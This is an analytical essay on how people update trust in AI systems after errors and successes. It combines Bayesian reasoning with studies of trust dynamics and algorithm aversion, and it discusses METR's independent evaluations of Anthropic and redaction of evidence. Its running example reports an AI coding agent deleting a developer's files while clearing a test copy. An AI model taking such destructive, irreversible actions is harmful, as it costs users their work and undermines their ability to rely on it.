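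A company's assurance hardly changes a listener's mind, while its admission of a problem is almost enough to convince them. The listener isn't biased for reacting so differently to the two.

The second premise is the weakest, because lying can bring large penalties, as it did for Cruise. If the threat of penalties cut the share of developers with unsafe systems who call them safe from 80 to 20 per cent, the likelihood ratio of an assurance would rise from 1.2 to almost 5.

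The argument also doesn't explain Siegrist and Cvetkovich's first study, where the difference did not depend on the source's credibility. Nor does it apply to people who act on bad news without believing it. Someone who hears a rumour that an agent deletes files may stop using it for a week even if they think the rumour is probably false, because losing the files would be worse than a week's inconvenience.

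### Critics have interests too

Warnings of danger also serve the interests of those who give them, because they help campaign groups raise money, rivals win customers and newspapers win readers. If a group calls most systems dangerous, the same verdict on one more system is weak evidence. In the table, it lowers the chance that the system is safe only from 50 to 40 per cent. If that group calls a system safe, its verdict is much stronger evidence than the developer's. The argument therefore supports giving more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest, whether the news is good or bad.

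Interests also affect some kinds of statement more than others. A journalist who wants readers can choose the month's most alarming incident but can't easily invent one, because the company could refute it with its logs. A report of a specific event that others can check therefore deserves more belief than a critic's overall verdict. But the number of such reports is still a poor guide to how common the events are.

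Sometimes it isn't clear where the speaker's interest lies. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. That is an admission to people who fear that AI development could outrun human control, but a selling point to investors, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that year at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion. Readers who suspect the company of playing down the speed-up will assume the true figure is higher, while those who suspect it of boasting will assume it is lower.

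### Letting outsiders deliver the news

A developer can make its good news more credible by letting outsiders examine the evidence and publish what they find. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied the report along with unpublished material and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

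This shows only that Anthropic had not made its case, not that the risk was high. It also makes METR's favourable verdicts more valuable. The value of an evaluator's approval depends largely on how likely it is to approve an unsafe system, and an evaluator that sometimes publicly disagrees with the company it is examining is less likely to do so.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report, that six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly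 the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can make them remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

A financial conflict of interest is less obvious here than in ordinary auditing. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

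Giving up the veto was a real concession. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under earlier terms that let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But even an unused veto can reduce credibility, because an evaluator who knows the company could block a harsh review has a reason to write a milder one.

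A veto also makes a good review weaker evidence if a company can consult several evaluators and publish only the reviews it likes. Suppose three evaluators each have the error rates in the table and make mistakes independently. The chance that at least one approves an unsafe system is 39 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a single evaluator. A safe system is almost certain to get at least one good review. If readers know only that such a review exists, its likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 2.6.

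Redactions cause a different problem, as two METR reports of 5 November showed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The other report estimated how much Anthropic's research had sped up. Brinsa writes that most of the team thought the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

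Readers could not see much of the reasoning behind that estimate. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so a second opinion would have been especially useful. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment much more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

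Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, since speeding up rivals could add to the risk METR was assessing. But the company decides what counts as confidential, and the same information may also be embarrassing.

METR's right to comment on redactions provides a partial check. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, METR (2026) examined all five redactions. It pointed out that one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, but concluded that disclosing the redacted text would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Readers could therefore be fairly confident that they weren't missing much, whereas METR's comments in November indicated that they were.

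Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can evaluate them. Otherwise a company could choose a friendly evaluator and outsiders couldn't tell. Cotra took part in METR's own investigations, so the argument has some of the force of a statement against interest, because it implies that readers shouldn't take METR's word.

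METR's independence is disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), written a month before the access began, argues that it is not. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. If friendship raised METR's chance of approving an unsafe system from 15 to 45 per cent, the likelihood ratio of its approval would fall from 6 to 2. The February review is evidence against an effect that large, although criticising a company's argument is easier than telling friends that their model is dangerous.

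OpenAI took a similar approach in mid-November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would work inside the company within agreed limits. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A delay needn't make a report less credible, but it can make it less useful. METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models came out almost four months after the date it covered. With a longer wait, the public might learn about a model only after the company had replaced it. It would be worse if a company asked for more time only when a report was unfavourable and the evaluators agreed, because the published record would then always look better than the full one.

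## When one failure should outweigh many successes

A likelihood ratio can measure the strength of a failure as evidence, just as it can for a developer's assurance. The ratio is the probability of the failure if the system is unsound, divided by its probability if the system is sound. Successes have a likelihood ratio too, and comparing the two ratios shows how many successes one failure should outweigh, which could be ten or ten thousand.

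### Updating the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. If one agent in 100 is unsound, the odds that a given agent is unsound are 1 to 99. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a sound agent destroys its user's files once in 100,000 tasks and an unsound one does so once in 1,000. These rates are invented, and the example assumes that one task doesn't affect the next. An unsound agent is 100 times as likely to destroy the files on a given task, so a single deletion multiplies the odds that the agent is unsound by 100. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 99 that the agent was unsound would now have odds of 100 to 99, or a probability of just over 50 per cent.

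A success favours soundness, but only barely. The sound agent gets through a task without destroying anything 99.999 per cent of the time and the unsound one 99.9 per cent of the time, which gives a ratio of about 1.001. Each further success multiplies the odds by the same small amount, so the number of successes needed to cancel one failure is

n = ln 100 ÷ ln (0.99999 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 4,650

The two events differ in diagnosticity, or how well an observation separates one hypothesis from another. The developer whose files Claude Code deleted had first watched it complete ten tasks. At these rates, someone who started out undecided would have put the chance that the agent was sound at 50.2 per cent after the ten tasks and at 1 per cent after the deletion.

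If this person is undecided about whether the agent is sound, the next success raises their probability that it is by about 0.025 percentage points, while a failure lowers it by 49. The fall is almost 2,000 times as large as the rise but almost 2,000 times less likely, so on average the person expects no change, and they aren't biased against the agent. When failures are rare, even a perfect reasoner's trust grows in tiny steps and occasionally falls sharply.

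A long record of success gives trust some protection against a single failure. After 10,000 successes, the same person would be 99.995 per cent sure that the agent was sound, and one deletion would lower that only to 99.5 per cent.

### When failures are common

The asymmetry comes from the rates, so different rates can shrink or reverse it. In each row of the table, the person is trying to tell a better system from a worse one.

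| Better system fails | Worse system fails | How much one event cancels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | 1 time in 10,000 | One failure cancels about 46,500 successes |
| 1 time in 100,000 | 1 time in 1,000 | One failure cancels about 4,650 successes |
| 20% of the time | 40% of the time | One failure cancels about 2.4 successes |
| 90% of the time | 99% of the time | One success cancels about 24 failures |

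A failure is equally strong evidence in the top two rows, since both give a ratio of 100. Offsetting it takes ten times as many successes in the first row because each success there is even weaker evidence. The third row might describe a program that guesses which customers will cancel a subscription. The last might describe one that attempts very hard mathematical problems, where failure is expected and so even one correct proof is impressive.

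People seem to judge one another in a similar way. Bad acts weigh more than good ones in judgments of morality, but good performances weigh more than bad ones in judgments of ability. *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, by Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov, attributes both patterns to people's belief that immoral acts and outstanding performances are rare.

Rarity doesn't determine how long a bad impression should last. Rothbart and Park's participants expected to be slow to change their minds about someone dishonest. But *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* reports that people are less certain about the morality of those who behave badly. Less certain beliefs should change more in response to new evidence, so distrust may be easier to reverse than Slovic supposed, provided that people still see the evidence.

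### Learning from an AI's confidence

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people adjust how much weight they give an AI's errors and successes to suit the particular system. The 200 participants each played 50 rounds of a game. In each round, they watched coloured dots for a second, then saw which colour an AI had picked as having the most dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgment was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

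The AI was right half the time for every participant, but its confidence followed one of four patterns. The best policy was to believe the AI when its confidence was above 50 per cent in the standard pattern, 75 per cent in the overconfident pattern and 25 per cent in the underconfident pattern. In the fourth pattern, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In the last ten rounds, participants judged correctly 86 to 88 per cent of the time with the first three patterns and 69 per cent of the time with the fourth.

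Li and Steyvers then fitted a learning model to these judgments. In the model, a person's general trust in the AI, apart from its stated confidence, changes after each outcome by the size of the surprise multiplied by a learning rate. Errors weighed more than successes for the overconfident AI, with a rate of 0.46 after an error and 0.29 after a success. Successes weighed more for the underconfident AI, with a rate of 0.51 after a success and 0.14 after an error, even though both AIs were wrong equally often. The rates were more even for the other two patterns.

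The model also tracked how much attention participants paid to the AI's stated confidence, and for this the rates were reversed. Participants adjusted their attention much more after successes (0.55) than after errors (0.05) when the AI was overconfident, but more after errors (0.49) than after successes (0.04) when it was underconfident.

A fixed bias towards bad news would not produce these reversals. Li and Steyvers conclude that people prioritize the most informative feedback. But the rates are weaker evidence for that than they look. Participants had to end up trusting the overconfident AI less and the underconfident one more, and fitting a model with separate rates for errors and successes may give the higher rate to whichever outcome moves trust in the required direction. Errors were also frequent in the game, and the bonus for each correct judgment was one cent. People may be less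 flexible when an error is rare and destroys a month of their work.

### Reputations that climb slowly and fall suddenly

*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) models a market in which customers update their beliefs about a firm whose product is of either high or low quality. Customers can't see the quality or how much the firm invests in it. The firm's reputation is the probability that customers assign to high quality, and it determines the price they will pay. From time to time a shock, such as a change in technology, makes the existing quality obsolete, and the new quality depends on whether the firm is investing at that moment.

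In one version, customers learn only from breakdowns, and only low-quality products break down. While nothing breaks and customers believe that the firm is investing, its reputation x grows according to

dx/dt = λ(1 − x) + μx(1 − x)

Here λ is the rate at which shocks arrive and μ is the rate at which low-quality products break down. The first term is the improvement customers expect from the firm's investment, and the second is what they infer from the absence of breakdowns. A single breakdown reduces reputation to zero because it proves that quality is low. Reputation therefore rises slowly and falls at once, even though every customer in the model reasons correctly.

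Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn show that a firm with a high reputation invests because it would lose so much from a breakdown, while a firm below some threshold doesn't invest. After a breakdown, customers expect the firm to stop investing. That expectation keeps its reputation down and makes investment unprofitable, so the firm does stop. A range of thresholds is possible, so whether a firm with a middling reputation invests depends partly on whether customers think it will. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a consistent finding from a study of eBay, in which sellers who received negative feedback became more likely to receive more of it and to leave the site.

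Reputation behaves differently when customers learn from breakthroughs that only high-quality products achieve. It jumps to its maximum after a breakthrough, then drifts down. Firms with low reputations invest because they have the most to gain, while those at the top make little effort. A laboratory that became famous for one discovery may be in this position.

An AI agent fits neither version exactly, since even a sound agent sometimes fails. When breakdowns are imperfect evidence and investment is cheap, firms in one outcome of the model invest until their reputation is very high and then stop. Customers who are nearly certain of a product's quality hardly change their minds after one breakdown, so the firm has little to fear from it. In some other outcomes, a discredited firm gives up. So a regulator can't assume that fear for their reputation will keep all developers careful.

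The model also assumes that customers hear about every breakdown. If a firm can hide one, as Cruise thought it could, the threat of a collapse in trust gives it a reason to conceal failures as well as to prevent them.

### Updates and unintended uses

The calculation for the deleted files assumed that the agent stays the same after the failure. Developers often change a system after it fails, so this assumption may not hold. Suppose the probability that the agent is unsound is 50 per cent after the deletion, and its developer releases a repair that has an 80 per cent chance of removing the fault. If the repair introduces no new fault, the probability drops to 10 per cent before the agent has completed another task.

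The developer's word is weak evidence for the 80 per cent figure, though. Better evidence would come from a test that recreates the conditions of the failure, here a folder full of links to files elsewhere, and checks what the agent does.

An update also makes old successes less relevant. A robotaxi company may reasonably argue that a crash involved software it has since replaced, but then it can't give full weight to the safe miles that software drove. Discounting only the failures would make any system look better after each update.

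A failure may also happen outside the conditions a system was built for. Suppose a robotaxi approved only for dry roads skids on ice. If cars that are safe on dry roads skid on ice as often as cars that aren't, the likelihood ratio is 1 and passengers learn nothing about the car's safety on dry roads, though they do learn something about the company, which was supposed to keep its cars off ice. Makers also benefit from claiming after an accident that the use was unintended, so that excuse deserves more weight if they published the limits beforehand.

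The deletion is harder to excuse this way, because clearing out a test copy is ordinary work for a programming agent. The developer's lack of precautions made the damage worse, but the mistake is no less informative about the agent.

### Mistakes a person would not make

When a person fails at something easy, it is reasonable to think less of their ability overall. Suppose a strong pupil gets a simple sum wrong 1 per cent of the time and a weak one 20 per cent of the time. A wrong answer is then strong evidence that a pupil is weak, because a weak pupil is 20 times as likely to give one. If the strong pupil gets a hard problem wrong 60 per cent of the time and the weak one 95 per cent, a wrong answer is much weaker evidence, because the weak pupil is only about 1.6 times as likely to give one.

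In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI, even though the problems that are hard for AI may differ from those that are hard for us. They call this human projection. To test it, they collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82 per cent correctly, compared with 67 per cent for adults recruited online. Its error rate was about one in five both on problems that people found easy and on those they found hard.

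The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's performance expected it to do better on easier problems, giving it roughly a 90 per cent chance on the easiest and 65 per cent on the hardest. Each participant then made a prediction about one more problem, saw whether ChatGPT had solved a different one, and revised the prediction. Failures on problems that people find easy lowered their predictions more than failures on hard ones, and successes on hard problems raised them more than successes on easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that difficulty made a difference of about 5 percentage points after a failure and 13 after a success.

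Seeing more of the AI's work didn't always correct the error. In another experiment, 117 participants delegated 60 problems one by one, either to a person or to an AI, and saw each result. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both, so it was best to use the AI only for the hard problems. By the end, 34 per cent of participants chose the AI for everything when it was named Morgan and presented as human-like, compared with 15 per cent when the same AI was presented as a "black box". A larger first sample showed the same drop in overuse, but the share of participants who made the best choice didn't increase, apparently because many had misjudged which problems people found hard.

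The third experiment used a real chatbot, Dewey, which answers parents' questions by choosing from answers that people have checked. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers and then two useless ones. Half of them saw useless answers on a related subject, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was about the best brand. The other half saw stranger mistakes, such as an answer about baby food to the same question. A separate group of parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

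The strange mistakes reduced trust by 75 per cent more than the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39 per cent of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 per cent of the others. Only 1.3 per cent of the first group and 3.3 per cent of the second went on to use the chatbot.

Dreyfuss and Raux regard this as an overreaction, since most of Dewey's answers are useful and it doesn't group similar questions the way a person would. But the parents didn't know how Dewey chose its answers, and an absurd answer is a reasonable warning sign to someone who has seen only five answers. An absurd answer may also be less dangerous than a plausible wrong one, because nobody looking for a car seat will act on advice about baby food.

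Another gap in the argument is that it relies on a single model. ChatGPT's flat record in mathematics shows that human difficulty doesn't predict where that model fails, but easy mistakes could still help tell good models from bad ones. This would be true if better models made far fewer of them, as better pupils do. Finding out would require comparing several models.

*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares how difficult 100 puzzles were for people and for AI models, measured by the time people took and the length of the models' reasoning. Across all the puzzles, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for the models (correlations between −0.51 and −0.32). Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model. But within each type, people and models largely agreed about which puzzles were harder, with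 average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. The models also agreed closely with one another.

The results suggest a more careful rule, although the effort spent on a puzzle isn't the same as the chance of failing it. If a model fails an easy arithmetic puzzle, people should expect trouble with harder arithmetic but be slower to draw conclusions about other kinds of task. It is better to judge what counts as "easy" by what other models can do, so failing a task they all do easily would be a bad sign even if people find it hard.

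That rule may not come naturally. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. But errors on easy tasks don't always put people off more than errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool making one, three or five errors in ten attempts to draw diagrams, with the errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average and the others bid 25, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. People may not have minded the odd pattern of errors because it was easy to learn.

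### Believing less and caring more

After a failure, people may trust a system less because they think another failure is more likely or because they have realised how much harm one would do. Only the first reason means they now believe the system is less reliable.

Suppose each task saves the developer $20, and losing the files would cost $50,000. With a 1 per cent chance that the agent is unsound, the expected loss is about $1 a task, so the agent is worth using. If a deletion raises that chance to 50 per cent, the expected loss rises to about $25, more than the $20 saved, and the agent is no longer worth using. But if backups would cut the cost of a deletion to $5,000, the expected loss falls to about $2.50 and the developer should carry on, even though the chance that the agent is unsound is still 50 per cent. Real estimates of failure rates and harm are much less certain than these.

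The size of the harm is sometimes also evidence about the agent. If sound agents make only small mistakes, a huge one strongly suggests an unsound agent. In the developer's case, though, much of the harm was due to the number of links in the folder. The same mistake in a folder with one link would have done far less damage and revealed almost as much about the agent.

### How far trust should fall

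Researchers can call a fall in trust excessive only by comparing it with some benchmark. A common one, used in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), treats a person's initial opinion as if it came from a number of earlier observations, S. If the person expects the AI to be right with probability p and then sees c successes and f failures, the expected accuracy becomes

(pS + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

If someone expects 90 per cent accuracy and S is 10, one success raises the estimate to 90.9 per cent and one failure lowers it to 81.8, so the failure changes it nine times as much. If the person had expected 50 per cent, a success and a failure would have had equal effects. A failure should also change a firmer opinion less. It should lower an estimate of 90 per cent to 75 when S is 5, but only to about 86 when S is 20. A drop of 15 points could therefore be right for a newcomer and far too large for an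 experienced user.

People on average revise their beliefs too little by a benchmark of this kind. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants updated their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. That figure pools successes and failures, so it doesn't show whether participants underreacted to both equally.

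Bids for the diagram tool also fell only a little, from 27 cents among people who had seen one error in ten attempts to 21 cents among those who had seen five. If those error rates had continued, the chance to use the tool would have been worth about 45 and 25 cents respectively. Participants had reason not to lower their bids by the full 20 cents, because ten attempts are a small sample and they had to write their own instructions for the tool, but a drop of 6 cents still looks mild.

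Whether people overreact or underreact to evidence depends on how strong it is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two possibilities was true. People overreacted to evidence with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8 and underreacted to anything stronger. They treated very weak signals as twice as strong as they were.

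Critics of public overreaction usually fear the opposite. If the formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their data also held for much more extreme evidence, people would treat the deletion as favouring "unsound" by about 17 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. They would give each success more than four times its proper weight, and about 610 successes would restore their trust instead of 4,650. That is a long extrapolation from an abstract task to losing files. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people pay too little attention to the number of signals, which would slow the recovery, and users may not notice most successes.

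An experiment to detect overreaction would keep the harm the same and change only what the failure reveals about the agent. Researchers could describe the deletion to everyone, then tell half of them that engineers had traced it to a faulty disk that would have misled any agent. People who are reacting to what the failure shows about the agent should regain most of their trust on hearing this, and people whose trust stays just as low are overreacting. The researchers would need to ask separately how likely another deletion is and whether the person would use the agent again, because someone who has just read about thousands of lost files may sensibly think another deletion is unlikely and still not want to use the agent.

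## How users' trust in AI changes after errors and successes

Most early experiments on trust in machines measured it once, with a questionnaire at the end of a session. A single rating doesn't show how trust changed during the session. Two people may both finish at 60 out of 100, though one rose slowly from 40 and the other just dropped from 90. To measure marginal trust, the change in trust from one trial to the next, researchers need a rating after every trial.

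In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray studied trust in automation using a simulated pasteurization plant. Participants ran its pumps and heater manually or automatically and rated their trust after each trial. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply on the two trials when a pump failed. Because there were only two failures, it was hard to tell whether people were reacting to the failures themselves or to how unexpected they were.

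### Forty trials with an imperfect assistant

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) made failures much more common. Their simulated image-recognition program was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, though participants knew only that it was imperfect. The 75 participants saw 150 pictures for two seconds each, then did 40 memory trials. In each trial, they chose which of two pictures they remembered, saw the program's suggestion and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was correct, which also showed whether the program had been right. At the end of each trial, they marked their trust in the program on a line, which was scored from 0 to 100.

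| Participant's first answer | Program's suggestion | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

The fairest comparisons are between rows that differ only in whether the program's suggestion was right. When both of the participant's answers were wrong, a wrong suggestion lowered trust by 4.2 points and a right one raised it by 1.6. When both answers were right, a wrong suggestion lowered trust by 3.7 points and a right one raised it by 1.2. Wrong suggestions therefore changed trust about 2.6 times as much as right ones in the first case and 3.1 times as much in the second. Both differences were moderate (0.66 and 0.62 standard deviations).

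When people lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success, this need not be a bias. If we treat a person's initial opinion as a number of earlier observations, a failure should lower their trust p ÷ (1 − p) times as much as a success raises it, where p is the accuracy they expected. That is 2.3 times for a program they expected to be right 70 per cent of the time, 4 times at 80 per cent and 9 times at 90 per cent. Yang and colleagues observed ratios near the bottom of this range.

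The comparison is rough because a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy. The benchmark also predicts a larger ratio for a more reliable program, but Yang and colleagues found that reliability did not significantly affect the size of the changes. However, with about 25 people at each reliability level, they could easily have missed an effect.

Although each failure lowered trust by more than a success raised it, the gains added up, and participants ended up trusting the more accurate programs more. At the average rates in the table, trust would hold steady if the program were right somewhere between 72 and 76 per cent of the time, and would rise if it were right more often. After the last trial, people whose program was right 70 per cent of the time rated their trust at 56.6 on average, compared with 73.8 at 80 per cent and 81.6 at 90 per cent.

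Trust also fell more when an error led participants to a wrong final answer. When they started with the right answer and the program suggested a wrong one, trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up wrong and by 3.7 if they ended up right (a difference of 0.36 standard deviations). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the program had made the same kind of mistake in both cases. However, participants chose whether to follow the program. They may have followed it mostly when they trusted it most, so their trust had further to fall.

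Successes raised trust more when the participant had needed the help. A right suggestion raised trust by 1.9 points if it corrected a participant's wrong answer, but by only 1.2 if the participant was already right. An AI agent may gain less trust from tasks its user could easily have done alone.

### The supposed ratio of 1.5 to 1

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) says that a 2021 meta-analysis by Peter Hancock and colleagues confirmed a ratio of about 1.50 between the trust lost from failures and the trust gained from successes. A general figure like this would help predict how quickly trust recovers.

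That meta-analysis, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, combines studies of which features of people, robots and settings predict trust, and its abstract contains no ratio. Kalluri reproduces only correlations from it, such as 0.60 between a robot's performance and people's trust in it. A correlation can't give the ratio, because it would be the same whether good robots gained a lot of trust or bad ones lost a lot. Kalluri also gives two sizes for the meta-analysis, 69 studies with 7,769 participants in one place and 142 studies with 7,458 in another. The figure of 1.50 should not be used as an established result.

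The simulation itself produced ratios between 0.07 and 0.55, which Kalluri attributes to the model's built-in ways of repairing trust. But the model is a poor guide to how people behave, because its simulated workers trusted their robots most in the scenario where the robot was unreliable and only 33.4 per cent of tasks succeeded.

White and Eiser's reanalysis of the nuclear news items also gave a ratio of about 1.5, but it was based on students' predictions about a power plant. The ratio for the picture-memory program was nearer 3. In Li and Steyvers's game, either errors or successes could weigh more, depending on how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. There is no good evidence for a general ratio and little reason to expect one, since the ratio should depend on how often a system fails and how much harm the failures do.

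### People whose trust moves differently

An average change of four points can hide large differences between people. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, asked 130 people to monitor 100 sites with the help of drones. In each ten-second trial, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while deciding whether any of four photographs showed a person. A detector announced "Danger" or "Clear", but participants had to leave the joystick task if they wanted to check the photographs themselves. They rated their trust after every trial.

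Chung and Yang used a clustering program to sort the participants by the way their ratings changed. It produced three groups:

- Bayesian decision makers, whose trust changed roughly as a statistical learning model would predict.
- Oscillators, whose trust swung up and down dramatically.
- Disbelievers, whose trust stayed very low.

Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of the technology from the start. They were also the least likely to act on the detector's announcement without checking. Chung and Yang could predict a person's group from seven personal characteristics with 70 per cent accuracy.

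Clustering programs will divide almost any set of people into groups, so the three types may be less distinct than their names suggest. But two earlier experiments with more reliable systems found the same three types. In a study of an automated vehicle, another team found a confident group and a sceptical one. The confident group began with more trust, lost it more slowly after a failure and regained more of it.

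The users who disbelieved the detector may have been right to do so. It was correct only 62 to 70 per cent of the time, and its "Danger" alerts were less reliable than its "Clear" announcements. In the 62 per cent version, 36 of the 44 "Danger" alerts were false alarms, while 54 of the 56 "Clear" announcements were correct. A well-calibrated user would have checked nearly every "Danger" alert and very few "Clear" announcements, but a single trust rating can't show whether anyone did.

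### Whether people punish machines more than humans

The idea that people judge machines' mistakes especially harshly comes from research on statistical forecasting. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments, reported in *Algorithm Aversion*, in which participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither. Participants then chose whether their rewards would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm forecast had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake.

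One explanation, described in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, is that people expect algorithms to be perfect, so they treat any error as a sign that the whole system is inadequate. They more readily blame a person's error on circumstances. On this account, the expectation is more at fault than the reaction to the error, and that expectation may weaken as people get used to chatbots that make mistakes.

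"Algorithm aversion" has since come to cover two claims. One is that people generally prefer a human to a machine. The other is that an error costs a machine more trust than it would cost a human. The large meta-analyses of 2025 and 2026 are mainly informative about the first:

- Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations). They argue that it depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly and is often a product of how researchers study it.
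- Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026) combined 468 results from 82,751 people and found that customers respond less favourably, on average, when firms introduce AI agents.
- *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) argues that people's preference depends on whether they think the AI is more capable than a human and whether they want individual treatment. People readily turn to AI to forecast stock trends, for example, according to MIT Sloan's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025).

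A general dislike of AI would produce a negative average even if errors reduced trust in AI and in humans by the same amount. Testing whether errors reduce trust in AI more than trust in humans requires an experiment in which a human and an AI make the same error.

OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary of a research article with the same title, describes two experiments in which participants received advice from either an AI or a human expert on estimating weights or rating attractiveness. The adviser was accurate at first, then made a large error, and some advisers then apologized. The researchers measured reliance by how far participants moved from their own first estimate towards the advice, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. After an error and an apology, reliance fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. If someone's first guess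 was 20 kilograms away from the advice, they would move 9 kilograms less towards the AI's figure and about 7 less towards the human's.

This supports the claim, but the gap was modest and appeared only in what people did, not in how much confidence they said they had in the advice. If participants relied more on the AI before it made a mistake, that may also help explain the larger fall.

Errors reduce trust in humans too. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students choosing courses with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid choice, and either the adviser or an AI caught the mistake before the schedule was final. Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake, even though every schedule ended up correct. Their trust in the AI did not detectably change, whether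 or not it had just caught an error.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) then showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg, in which the technician made either two mistakes or none. When they combined the two experiments, mistakes again lowered trust in the human but not detectably in the AI. They did not test whether the effect on trust differed significantly between the human and the AI.

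The AI never made an error in either experiment, so these results don't contradict Dietvorst and colleagues. But they show that people don't automatically blame the machine when work it shares with a human goes wrong. They also suggest that an AI may get little credit for correcting a human's mistake. Some of the credit may have gone to the technician, whose expertise participants rated at 5.71 out of 7 when an AI monitored the scan automatically and 4.61 when there was no AI. The course-planning experiment showed no such benefit.

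There are still too few direct comparisons to establish how much more trust people lose in a machine than in a person after an error, or for which tasks. The original claim is plausible for numerical forecasts and estimates, where people expect machines to excel, but the evidence does not establish it for AI in general. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, a review of research on AI advice, similarly concludes that resistance to such advice is "neither universal nor stable".

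### Large errors and late errors

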